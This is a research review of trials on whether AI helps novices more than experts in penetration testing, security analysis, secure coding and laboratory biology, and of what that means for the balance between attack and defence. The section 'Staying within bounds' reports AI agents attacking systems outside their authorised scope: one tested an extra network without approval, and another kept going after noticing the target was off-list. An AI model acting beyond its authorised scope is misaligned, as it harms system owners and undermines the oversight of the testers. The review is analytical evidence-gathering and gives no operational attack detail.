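It is less clear how long AI will need human help to get an attack through to the internal networks. The researchers ran the AI alone only once, and a stronger model might have succeeded. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could break into a better-protected simulated network without human help. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests on real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy tasks and 30% of the medium ones, up from 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

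### Checking the findings

People have to check a penetration test report before the system's owner can rely on it, whereas a computer rejects wrong flags in a hacking contest. In *Beyond Automation*, expert reviewers rejected 25.5% of the findings that testers with AI submitted, because the evidence was inadequate or the finding was not distinct from another.

The testers without AI were not much more accurate. The totals imply that reviewers rejected about 19% of their findings. The testers with AI submitted 411 findings, compared with 139 from those without it, and had about 105 rejected, compared with 27. With AI, the owner learned of more real weaknesses to fix, but the reviewers had about three times as many findings to check.

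Careful testers could prevent some of the errors. One AI-written report described a suspected password-reset weakness as an account takeover, although nobody had taken over an account. Another tester, working on the same weakness, told the AI to state that the attack was incomplete, and it did so in the final report. Testers also caught omissions by asking the AI to review its earlier notes. The study did not report results by experience, so it cannot show whether more experienced testers were better at preventing or catching these errors.

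### Staying within bounds

The clearest harm from AI was that more testers attacked systems they had no permission to attack. Of the 20 testers with AI, 15 did this at least once, compared with two of the 20 without it. Four testers took 87% of the 505 out-of-scope actions in the AI group, but the problem was still much more common among the other 16 than among testers without AI.

Testers who get further into a network come across more forbidden systems, so AI's success may explain part of the increase in out-of-scope actions. It cannot explain the whole increase, because the AI working alone took 73 such actions without getting into any internal network. Sixteen of the 20 people who worked with AI had fewer than 73, which suggests that human supervision often helped.

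In one case, the AI discovered an additional network and began testing it without requesting approval. In another, it suggested an out-of-scope network as the next target, and the tester selected it. The AI later identified that the network was not on the original list, but continued because it treated the tester's choice as permission. A third tester noticed that the proposed targets were out of scope and stopped the AI before it acted.

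The researchers also surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, nearly all of them in China. Among the 60 who mainly gave AI a goal and let it choose the steps, 43% said that AI going beyond the agreed limits was one of their two most common problems. Only one of the 18 who used AI just for help with small tasks said the same. Even if AI could do all the technical work, 85% of respondents would keep a person involved, most often to control risks and enforce limits.

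*Beyond Automation* recommends that companies enforce these limits with technical controls, such as blocking network access to forbidden systems, because people cannot watch everything an agent does. Criminals don't need such controls because no one has set limits on what they may attack, although reckless actions may make them easier to detect. Keeping an agent within bounds is therefore extra work mainly for the people who test systems for defenders.

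## Security analysts: what assistance does for defenders

Penetration testers look for weaknesses before an attack, while security analysts look for signs that one has begun. Many analysts work in a security operations centre, a team that monitors an organisation's computers. Software raises alerts about suspicious activity and groups related alerts into incidents. An analyst decides whether each incident is a false alarm. If the incident is real, the analyst works out what the attacker has done and responds, for example by disconnecting a computer or removing someone's access.

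*From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo et al., 2026) describes a common division of security analysts' work. Analysts with up to two years' experience follow written procedures, those with three to five years connect evidence from different systems, and those with six or more do the hardest technical work. There is usually more work than they can finish. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) cites an estimate that 67% of incidents go unresolved. If AI let a beginner work like a senior analyst, defenders could clear much more of this backlog.

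### Microsoft's two trials

Microsoft tested this idea with Copilot for Security, an AI assistant built into its monitoring software. The version it tested is now about three years old, but few other trials of defensive work compare novices with experts. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) covers 149 novices and 147 professionals. The novices, tested in October 2023, had basic IT skills but did not need security expertise. The professionals, tested in December 2023 and January 2024, provided security services to large companies, and 110 of them had at least five years' experience.

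Microsoft randomly gave half of each group access to Copilot. The test used two simulated attacks, one with ransomware and one in which a fraudster had taken over an email account. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about the attacker's scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response. They also wrote a summary, which an AI model checked for 15 key facts.

In the table below, a negative gap means that the novices were ahead.

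| | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Professionals without AI | Professionals with AI | Gap without AI | Gap with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported total (out of 15) | 7.15 | 9.67 | 9.07 | 9.74 | 1.92 | 0.07 |
| Scripts (out of 5) | 2.87 | 3.84 | 3.54 | 3.97 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Incident facts (out of 5) | 2.88 | 3.59 | 3.15 | 3.13 | 0.27 | −0.46 |
| Response (out of 5) | 2.70 | 3.87 | 2.95 | 2.97 | 0.25 | −0.90 |
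| Sum of these three sections | 8.45 | 11.30 | 9.64 | 10.07 | 1.19 | −1.23 |
| Key facts in summary (out of 15) | 5.89 | 10.61 | 4.67 | 6.95 | −1.22 | −3.66 |

Based on the reported totals, Copilot closed 96% of the skill gap between novices and professionals. Few experiments in any field have found a reduction this large, and there are good reasons to doubt the figure.

### How much of the narrowing survives

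The totals don't match the sections they are supposed to combine. If we add up the sections, novices with Copilot beat professionals by more than a point rather than just catching up with them. The mismatch may be because the section averages leave out people who skipped a section, while the total counts their missing answers as zero. Edelman and colleagues say that many novices without Copilot gave up and guessed or left questions blank, but they do not explain the mismatch.

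The summary scores are more doubtful because, even without AI, novices included more of the key facts than professionals did. People with no security training are unlikely to have understood the attacks better. Professionals may have written more briefly, or made less effort on a test that had no consequences for their jobs. Copilot users could also paste in the AI's summary, so a high score doesn't show that they understood it. The AI grader counted key facts but did not check for false or unsupported claims.

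If the professionals also took less care over the multiple-choice questions, the test understated their lead. It also understated their lead because Microsoft gave them none of the tools they normally use. Suppose that with those tools they would have scored 11, whether or not they had Copilot. The gap would then have fallen from 3.85 points to 1.33, a reduction of 65% instead of 96%.

The trial also asked people to explain scripts, summarise incidents and recommend responses, all of which Copilot had features for. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that real work will not match Copilot's abilities so closely, and that analysts must also figure out "what needs figuring out". Both incidents in the trial were attacks, so it couldn't show whether Copilot helps novices recognise false alarms, which is a large part of a junior analyst's job.

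Microsoft was testing its own product, and participants knew whether they had it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that nobody has independently replicated the result.

Still, the finding that novices gained more holds up fairly well. Copilot was randomly assigned within each group, so each group's gain is more reliable than the comparison of their starting points. By the reported totals, novices gained 2.52 points and professionals 0.67. By the sum of the sections, they gained 2.85 and 0.43. Either way, novices gained about two points more. The paper does not test whether that difference could be due to chance, but it probably isn't. The difference would fall short of statistical significance only if the novices' scores had a standard deviation of more than five points on a 15-point scale.

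Copilot helped novices more than professionals on these questions. The trials don't show that it made novices as good as professionals, and the 96% figure is not a reliable estimate of how much Copilot narrowed the gap.

### Time savings

Edelman and colleagues estimate that Copilot saved novices 26% of their time and professionals 23%. Both figures compare Copilot users' times with the estimated time people without Copilot would have needed to match their accuracy, rather than the time they actually took. This adjustment matters a lot for novices. Those without Copilot took only about five minutes longer, partly because so many gave up, while those with Copilot believed it had saved them 38 minutes.

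Overall time savings were similar for the two groups but differed by task. Copilot saved novices 22% of their time on scripts and professionals 10%, but on the written summary it saved novices 29% and professionals 46%. Professionals were 26% slower with Copilot on the response questions, perhaps because these questions took them little time and Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open. These results show no consistent sign that AI narrowed the gap in speed.

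### Less and more experienced people in the same trial

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) reports a later Microsoft trial that tested 181 freelancers with different amounts of experience at the same time. This design avoids comparing groups that the company recruited and tested separately. IT administrators manage who can sign in to an organisation's systems and which devices can connect. The tasks included working out why a sign-in had failed and why a device broke company policy. Access to Copilot raised the average score from 5.18 to 6.97 out of 11.

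| | Up to 3 years' experience | More than 3 years' experience |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gain, sign-in problems | 57.1% | 43.0% |
| Accuracy gain, device management | 33.5% | 16.2% |
| Time saved, sign-in problems | 50.1% | 45.2% |
| Time saved, device management | 12.6% | 30.2% |

Less experienced people gained more accuracy on both kinds of task, but neither difference was statistically significant. The ratio of more experienced to less experienced people's scores fell by an estimated 9% on sign-in problems and 13% on device management, compared with 21% in the earlier trials. Some of this difference is expected, because the earlier trials compared untrained people with professionals, who differ more than people with two and four years' experience.

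On sign-in problems, the gap in points narrowed only if, without Copilot, experienced administrators scored less than 1.33 times as high as the others (57.1 / 43.0). Bono and Xu do not report those scores. A quarter of the people without Copilot used another AI, usually ChatGPT, so the trial measured what Copilot added to the help people could already find. The trial is weak evidence for skill compression, though it points in the same direction as the earlier trials.

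### AI in working operations centres

Data from real operations centres can show whether such gains carry over to everyday work, but they provide little information about skill. Bono, Grana and Xu matched 89 organisations that adopted Copilot in 2024 with similar ones that did not, and compared how long analysts took to resolve 95,522 incidents. They found no clear change in the first two months. In the third, adopters resolved incidents in about 30% less time than expected, a result that was only just statistically significant.

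Something other than Copilot could explain this. An organisation with a bigger security budget might buy Copilot and hire more analysts in the same month. Analysts can also close incidents faster by investigating them less thoroughly. *Generative AI in Live Operations*, a follow-up by Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025), is a little reassuring about thoroughness, because adopters also had to reopen fewer incidents. But it does not rule out other changes at those organisations either, and neither study compares novices with experts.

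The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, ran a randomised trial of a newer kind of tool, an agent made by Dropzone AI that investigates alerts by itself. In July and August 2025, 148 people who worked in security operations or incident response each investigated two simulated alerts, one about unauthorised access to stored files and one about failed logins. The half who had the agent finished the first alert 45% faster than the others and the second 61% faster.

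The accuracy figures are less impressive than the study's publicity suggests. The Alliance said in its press release that people with AI were 22% to 29% more accurate, but Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) reports accuracy of 97% with AI and 86% without it on the first alert, and 85% and 81% on the second. The larger figures may measure something narrower, since Dropzone AI's *Beyond the Hype* page describes them as accuracy "in identifying required actions".

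Reports on the second alert were less complete than reports on the first, by 29% without AI and 16% with it. The Alliance attributes the smaller drop to resistance to fatigue, though the second alert may also have been harder. Both groups were about equally confident in their answers, which Virtualization Review presents as a sign that people did not rely on the AI too much. But average confidence can't show that, and we would need to know how confident people were when the AI was wrong.

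The participants varied in experience, so the trial could in principle have shown whether AI narrowed the gap between them, but the published summaries do not give results by experience. The Alliance says that Dropzone, a member that supported the project, had no influence on the content.

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 requests that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire made to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts chose what to ask for. About 31% of the requests were about commands, usually what a command found during an investigation would do. Another 22% were for help with writing, and 11% were about code. The model had no access to the company's security systems, so analysts had to decide what information to give it.

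The analysts rarely asked the AI to make the decision. CSIRO (2025), the Australian science agency that analysed the data, says that only 4% of requests were for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious. In the Copilot trials, by contrast, participants had to choose an answer and could ask the AI for help in choosing it. If analysts use AI mainly to explain evidence, those with better judgement may get more out of the explanation.

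The eSentire data can't be used to test this. Apart from three interns, everyone had three to five years' experience, and to protect the analysts' privacy, Singh and colleagues did not break down the requests by role or experience. Use was also very uneven, with one analyst making about 600 requests and 34 of the 45 using the model only lightly.

Even where AI speeds up analysts, the time they spend checking its output can cancel the benefit. Casoria and colleagues simulated the costs and savings of using AI in an operations centre, including the time spent checking its output and redoing incorrect work. Most of the set-ups lost money. The profitable ones used highly accurate AI, and savings grew mainly when it could work without a person checking each result. This is a simulation rather than an experiment, but it suggests that employers have a financial reason to reduce the checking that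 would catch the AI's mistakes.

### Secure coding and patching in 2026

Defenders also prevent attacks by writing secure code and fixing flaws. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 freelance developers to build part of a website using either no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini, or the paid version. They checked each working program for five common security problems and gave a point for each one the developer had avoided.

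| Average security score (out of 5) | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers without security experience | 1.80 | 2.12 | 2.68 |
| Developers with security experience | 1.81 | 2.04 | 2.00 |

Without AI, there was no gap between the more and less experienced groups, so the less experienced group's apparently much larger gain with AI cannot be skill compression. The researchers counted anyone who had taken a security course or worked on security in their spare time as experienced, and this apparently did not predict who would write secure code. Each group also had only 17 to 31 people. With the paid version, developers without security experience gained 0.69 points more than experienced developers, but a rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.25 to 1.63.

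Years of programming experience were a better indicator of skill. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code, and Jost and colleagues conclude that Gemini cannot fully replace this experience. That is probably right, but their analysis assumes that AI helps all programmers equally regardless of experience, so it can't show whether Gemini narrowed the gap between more and less experienced programmers.

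The benefits also depended on the type of flaw. Without AI, 40% of developers stored passwords insecurely, compared with 19% of those with Gemini. Gemini made almost no difference to whether developers checked users' input properly. Secure password storage has a standard solution that a developer can copy, while checking input requires working out what each part of the program should accept.

Fixing an existing flaw is harder to test, because a patch can look right and still leave the program open to attack. Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, call this a "fake fix" and have designed a trial to detect it. Participants can run one set of tests as they work, and the researchers then try attacks the participants have not seen. In a pilot with eight doctoral students and GPT-4o mini, half of the patches written with AI were secure, compared with 44% of those written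 without it, a difference of one patch out of 16.

The students knew little about the flaws and tended to trust the AI's output without much checking. The full trial will have about 60 developers. The researchers plan to compare more and less experienced developers only on how helpful they find the AI, not on how well they fix the flaws, so the trial will provide little evidence about whether AI narrows skill gaps.

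Two other studies looked at how experience affects people's judgement of AI-written code. In the coding sessions in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only two participants caught security problems that the task had not mentioned, and they had very different levels of seniority. Habits such as asking the AI about security seemed to matter more than years of experience, although two people are not enough to establish this. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) found that people with little Java experience were more likely to favour patches that fixed extra flaws or added security features. People with more security experience preferred patches that followed good coding practice or had several layers of checks. These preferences do not show whether reviewers could tell a good patch from a bad one.

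### Why these results cannot be compared with the attack trials

We can't tell whether AI helps defenders or attackers more by comparing the novices' 35% gain in the Copilot trial with the 18-point rise in the share of novices who finished RAND's easiest attack chain, because the two figures measure different things. Microsoft asked people questions with known answers about attacks that someone else had already detected and organised into incidents. RAND asked people to carry out a whole attack.

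The difference matters because the same improvement at each step can change the attacker's and defender's overall chances by very different amounts. In the earlier five-step attack, a novice with a 60% chance of success at each step completes the attack 8% of the time. If AI raises the chance at each step by a third, to 80%, the novice completes it 33% of the time, about four times as often. If AI also raises the defender's chance of noticing each step by a third, from 30% to 40%, the chance of noticing at least one of the five steps rises by only about a tenth, from 83% to 92%.

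That does not mean AI helped the attacker more. The share of attacks that nobody notices, which is the defender's failure rate, more than halves, from 17% to 8%. The size of the effect depends on whether we count single steps, completed operations or failures, and the attack and defence trials used different measures.

The trials also tested different people and different AI. Microsoft's novices had basic IT skills, while even the least experienced penetration testers had worked on real projects. The Copilot trials date from 2023 and early 2024, before the agents that solved all of RAND's challenges in 2026. Comparing these trials could make AI look better for attackers just because researchers tested attackers with newer tools.

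A fair comparison would have novices and experts attack and defend the same simulated network, give some people in each group the same AI, and measure how far the attackers got before the defenders stopped them. The network would also need plenty of harmless activity, so that defenders could not succeed by treating everything as an attack. The contests between AI attackers and AI defenders come closest to this design, but they had no human novices or experts, so they could not measure whether AI narrows the gap between them.

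## Biology: novices on the computer and in the laboratory

All the tasks described so far took place on a computer, where people could copy, send or run whatever the AI produced. Laboratory biology also requires manual skill, so it can show whether AI narrows a gap that is partly physical. AI helped novices a great deal on computer-based biology tasks, but little in a laboratory trial that used mid-2025 chatbots.

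Researchers measure uplift to novices in biology because lack of skill is one of the main barriers to misuse. Governments can control the materials for nuclear weapons, whereas biology mostly relies on common equipment and supplies, as Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Experts could already pose a threat without AI, so most AI companies' safety rules focus on whether a model would enable people who otherwise couldn't, according to Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Tests of models by themselves can no longer rule out that kind of uplift. METR notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions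 in their own specialities, but the score doesn't show whether a novice could use o3 to do the work.

### Written and coding tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on difficult biology tasks done entirely on a computer. Ten of them, with backgrounds such as English or philosophy, answered questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, usually did one long task each, with or without AI. AI users could choose among models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Everyone could search the internet, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

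AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The paper says that AI made them 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats the figure, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) with and without AI. The gain is large, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87) is well above 1. But novices with AI got more than four answers in five wrong, partly because on several tests they scored only if they picked out every correct statement in a list.

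AI users did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the eighth, everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, and people with AI scored 53%, compared with 58% for those without. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI was less useful there because nobody needed to search for the paper. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions for that task, so the result may be unreliable.

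Experts had taken four of the tests without AI, and novices with AI beat them on three. These are the published scores for three of the four:

| Test | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% |

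These results don't show skill compression, because the experts never had AI. On the virology test, experts outscored novices by 17.1 points when neither group had AI, so AI narrowed the gap only if experts with AI would have scored below 44.8%. On the pathogen test, the threshold was 61.9%. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

In an older trial, from 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with both experts and students, 50 of each. Gupta and colleagues summarise the result as mild uplift at most. Experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and students' by 0.25, which would widen the skill gap, but neither gain was statistically significant.

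### Worse than the model alone

On most tests, the best model working alone outscored the novices who were using AI. On the molecular biology test, for example, the model scored 49.2% and the novices scored 25.3%, so they missed at least 48% of the correct answers it could have given them.

Peh and colleagues' formula does not allow for this, because it assumes that people who can't do the task send in the AI's answer. These novices must sometimes have done something else. They may have asked the question badly, picked a weaker model, or replaced the AI's right answer with a wrong one.

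Zhang and colleagues think that many novices relied on the models too little. About 83% of AI users tried to verify the output, but novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Checking can lower the score of someone who can't tell which answer is better, though it is sensible in general. The novices were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident, those with AI were right about 45% of the time, and those without it about 35%.

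The comparison with the best model is a little unfair to the novices, since they could not know in advance which model would do best. On the pathogen test, the average model scored 41.1%, almost the same as novices with AI. Novices with AI clearly beat the best model on only one test, Humanity's Last Exam (27.8% to 21.1%). But a few participants had found questions from that test online, so the result is weak evidence that novices added anything to the model's own answers.

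A study of novices can understate the risk if they do worse than the model they are using, because a novice who just submitted the model's answer might do much better. For written tasks, testing the model alone may therefore be a better guide to what a novice could achieve. This does not apply to laboratory work, where the novice still has to carry out the experiment.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

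*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest laboratory trial. It followed 153 people, mostly undergraduates, through 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. None had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI but none in the laboratory techniques.

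The study had five tasks, and its main outcome was whether participants completed the three core ones. Four participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

So few people finished that this result is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from a success rate about three-quarters lower with AI to one 2.6 times as high. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 40.4% would succeed with AI and 18.8% without it. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

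Other measures suggest a modest benefit. On one task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. The difference in success fell just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session (79.7% with AI and 62.5% without). When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may not have helped.

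People with AI also got further through the tasks. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of people with AI than without it reached the step. That count overstates the advantage, because a group in which more people start a task will tend to be ahead at the later steps too. Still, the result resembles the RAND hacking trial, in which chatbots helped novices most at the start.

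The trial included no experts, so it can't directly measure whether AI narrows the skill gap between novices and experts. But if novices gain almost nothing from AI, the gap can close only if experts get worse.

A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had a result more favourable to AI, but only ten participants. Romero-Severson and colleagues gave five novices OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five the internet alone. Three with AI and one without completed a three-day experiment on the first attempt. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still do better by at least this much about a quarter of the time by chance. Specialists also helped people who got stuck. The paper's totals after a second attempt do not add up, so only the first-attempt results are worth using.

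### Unskilled hands or bad advice?

One explanation for the small gains is that laboratory work depends on tacit skill, which is hard to write down because it comes from experience or muscle memory. A chatbot can describe a technique, but the novice still has to perform it. Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that some techniques are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. In an early version of the Los Alamos study, the AI repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one.

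Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people group together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that basic hand techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. Part of their evidence is the large number of students who learn laboratory work. Most of those students have teachers, so this evidence is weaker for someone learning alone.

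The Hong trial gives some evidence that hand skill is not the main limit on uplift from AI. The researchers had expected one task to be hard because it relied on tacit skill, but more than half of the people without AI completed it. AI also helped most clearly on that task, where we would expect a lack of hand skill to limit its help the most.

Bad advice from the models explains some of the failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. One task began with a choice of materials and method, which participants could make entirely on the computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who reached this step as choosing the right materials. But many of the 56 had asked for several options, only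 some of them right, and the notebooks showed that just 29 used suitable materials and a suitable method in their last attempt.

Twelve people completed this task, which is 21% of the 56 who seemed to have chosen correctly but 41% of the 29 who actually had. The other 31 would have failed regardless of their manual skill. The 29 may have been more capable in general, so we can't assume that 41% of the others would have succeeded with better advice.

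Participants may also have used the models poorly. Some barely used them, and 40% never uploaded a picture, which might have helped the AI identify what had gone wrong. Heavier users were not detectably more successful on the one task Hong and colleagues checked, but the heaviest users may have been the people who were stuck, as in the reverse-engineering experiment.

Bad advice from a model is hard to separate from poor use of it, because a badly worded question can lead to a wrong answer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoided several of the earlier models' consequential mistakes and handled poor prompts better. Newer models could therefore help novices more even if the novices got no better at using them. A lack of tacit skill probably limits the help AI can give a novice, but this trial can't show by how much, because so many people failed before their manual skill was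 tested.

### Other trials and newer models

Gupta and colleagues compare eleven studies with human participants or expert graders, including their own. Most measured written plans or answers, and their results vary. Three took place in a laboratory, the Hong trial and two studies with only eight and ten participants. The contrast between results on the computer and in the laboratory therefore depends largely on two studies, which used different tasks and scored them differently.

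AI assistance does not always produce a large gain in written work either. Gupta and colleagues ran a trial of an unreleased Amazon model in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for misuse, and specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The trial found no "material" uplift in biology, defined as a statistically significant gain of at least 10% of the grading scale on both new plans and revisions of old ones. This result does not rule out a smaller gain.

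The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found a clearer benefit. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI. We can't tell how much AI contributed to that success without success rates for novices who lacked it.

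No published trial seems to have tested novices in a laboratory with the models of late 2026. METR, where one of the Hong trial's senior authors works, recommends running such trials every six months. The first such trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, although adding another model is fairly cheap once participants are recruited. Anthropic ran uplift trials with its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, but these tested written protocols and scenarios.

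Recent evidence from tests of models working without novices is mixed. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that leading agents matched or beat experts on biology tasks that required software. In one test, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully. Robots could spare novices some of the handwork, much as agents spare them typing commands in a hacking challenge. But someone still has to get access to a robot, load it and notice when it goes wrong.

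Deciding what to do after an experiment is harder for AI. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records from 20 real research decisions and asked them to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met only about 41% of the grading criteria. The criteria followed the original laboratory's decisions, so an equally good alternative could have scored badly. Even so, AI does not yet reliably supply this kind of judgement, which Jia and colleagues say takes novices years to acquire.

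### Biological defenders

None of these experiments measured uplift to biological defenders, such as diagnostic laboratory staff or outbreak investigators, and neither did any of the eleven studies that Gupta and colleagues compare. Their comparison covers only misuse, so it may omit relevant trials by medical or public health researchers.

The Hong trial offers a hint about how much chatbots would help trainees in diagnostic laboratories, who need some of the same basic skills as its participants. If chatbots did little to help novices learn those skills alone, they probably could not have replaced a trainee's supervisor in 2025. But trainees with a supervisor can ask whether the AI's advice is right, and the participants could not. Outbreak investigators work largely with records and data, so the computer-based results may be a better guide for them. Researchers could test this by giving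 new and experienced investigators the same simulated outbreak, with and without AI, and measuring how quickly they found its source and how often they identified the wrong one.

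## What narrower skill gaps do to the balance between attack and defence

People who expect AI to favour attackers often argue as follows:

1. AI helps novices more than experts.
2. Lack of skill prevents many attacks.
3. Defenders gain less from AI than attackers do, or gain later.
4. Therefore AI shifts the balance towards attack.

The attacker-defender balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent or limit the attack. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, traces the idea to Robert Jervis's 1978 theory of what makes states more or less likely to fight. In land warfare, the rule of thumb is that an invader needs an army three times the size of the defender's. Many people think attackers have the advantage in computer security, but scholars disagree.

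The balance has no single measure. Lohn notes that people may mean how much each side spends, how much damage attacks do, or even how much inconvenience defence causes, such as having to remember thirty passwords. AI could double the number of break-ins while halving the average damage, which would favour attackers by one measure and defenders by the other. The models below count successful attacks, so they cover only part of the balance.

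### How many people could attack

A simple, purely illustrative model shows how AI might add attackers. Suppose hacking skill follows a bell curve among 100,000 people, and an attack needs skill 2.5 standard deviations above average. Without AI, 621 people can carry it out. With AI, let each person's skill be the higher of their own level and the AI's:

assisted skill = max(own skill, AI's level)

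An AI at 2.4 is better than 99% of these people but adds no attackers, while an AI at 2.6 lets everyone carry out the attack.

| Skill the attack needs | People able without AI | With AI at 2.4 | With AI at 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2,275 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2.5 | 621 | 621 | 100,000 |
| 3.0 | 135 | 135 | 135 |

The two AIs narrow the skill gap by similar amounts. The AI at 2.4 closes 80% of the gap between an average person and an expert at 3.0, and the AI at 2.6 closes 87%. But for the attack that needs a skill of 2.5, the weaker AI adds nobody to those who can carry it out, while the stronger one adds 99,379 people.

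AI can also add attackers without narrowing the skill gap. If it raised everyone's skill by half a standard deviation, novices would be as far behind experts as before, but 2,275 people could carry out the attack instead of 621. So the argument holds if AI lifts many people past the skill level that some worthwhile attack requires, even if it doesn't help novices most.

This fits the results on RAND's harder challenges, which almost nobody finished with a chatbot but agents later solved every time. The real change would be less abrupt than in the model, because people differ in whether they can install an agent and notice when it stalls. The model also leaves out any benefit experts get from combining their skill with the AI's.

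Some attacks need a skill that AI does not supply. In biology, mid-2025 chatbots helped novices much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work, so an AI could be well above the threshold for planning an experiment and still enable few people to complete it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. We can't confirm that with the threshold model, because nobody knows the thresholds for such attacks.

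### Does lack of skill hold attackers back?

There is some evidence that a shortage of skilled attackers limits the number of attacks. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) argue that there are many more vulnerable companies than trained attackers, partly because people with the right skills can earn a good living legally. They note that Conti, a gang that locked victims' files and demanded payment, advertised jobs with demanding requirements. They also cite research in which it took about three weeks on average to turn a newly found flaw into a working attack.

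Irregular's *Offense at Scale* uses the term "attacker scarcity" for the protection that organisations get from the limited number of expert attackers. A software company with 50 employees faces little risk of an expert break-in, even if its defences are weak, because the experts have more valuable targets. Irregular has a commercial interest in the subject because it tests AI models for security risks, but its point does not depend on any particular estimate of what AI can do.

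Unskilled people could attack long before they had AI. In his July 2026 essay *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier recalls the "script kiddies" who used hacking tools written by others. He sees AI as speeding up a separation of ability from skill that began decades ago. Criminals also sell AI tools to each other. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) mentions FraudGPT, a chatbot for scammers that cost $200 a month.

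Attackers can reuse work that an expert has already done. The WannaCry attack of 2017 used a method of breaking into Windows that the US National Security Agency had known about for years and that hackers then leaked, so whoever launched the attack did not have to discover the flaw. If attackers can already copy the hardest part of the work, an AI that can do that part adds less than the threshold model implies.

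Skill also matters more to some attackers than to others. Lohn distinguishes six types. States already have large teams with advanced skills, and criminal groups can be quite skilled. Insiders, such as disgruntled employees, need less technical skill because they already have access. Terrorists, political activists and thrill seekers have usually been less skilled, so they could gain the most from a narrower gap. In an earlier forecast, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected AI tools to enable more states and other groups to break into systems.

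### Who would want to

The threshold model counts everyone who could attack, but most of them would not want to. Suppose 10 of the 100,000 people would attack if they were able. If their skills are typical of the population, on average only 0.06 of them can do it without AI (10 × 0.00621). With AI at 2.6, all ten can, a 161-fold increase. But people who want to attack have a reason to learn how. If five of the ten have already learned, AI only doubles the number of attackers.

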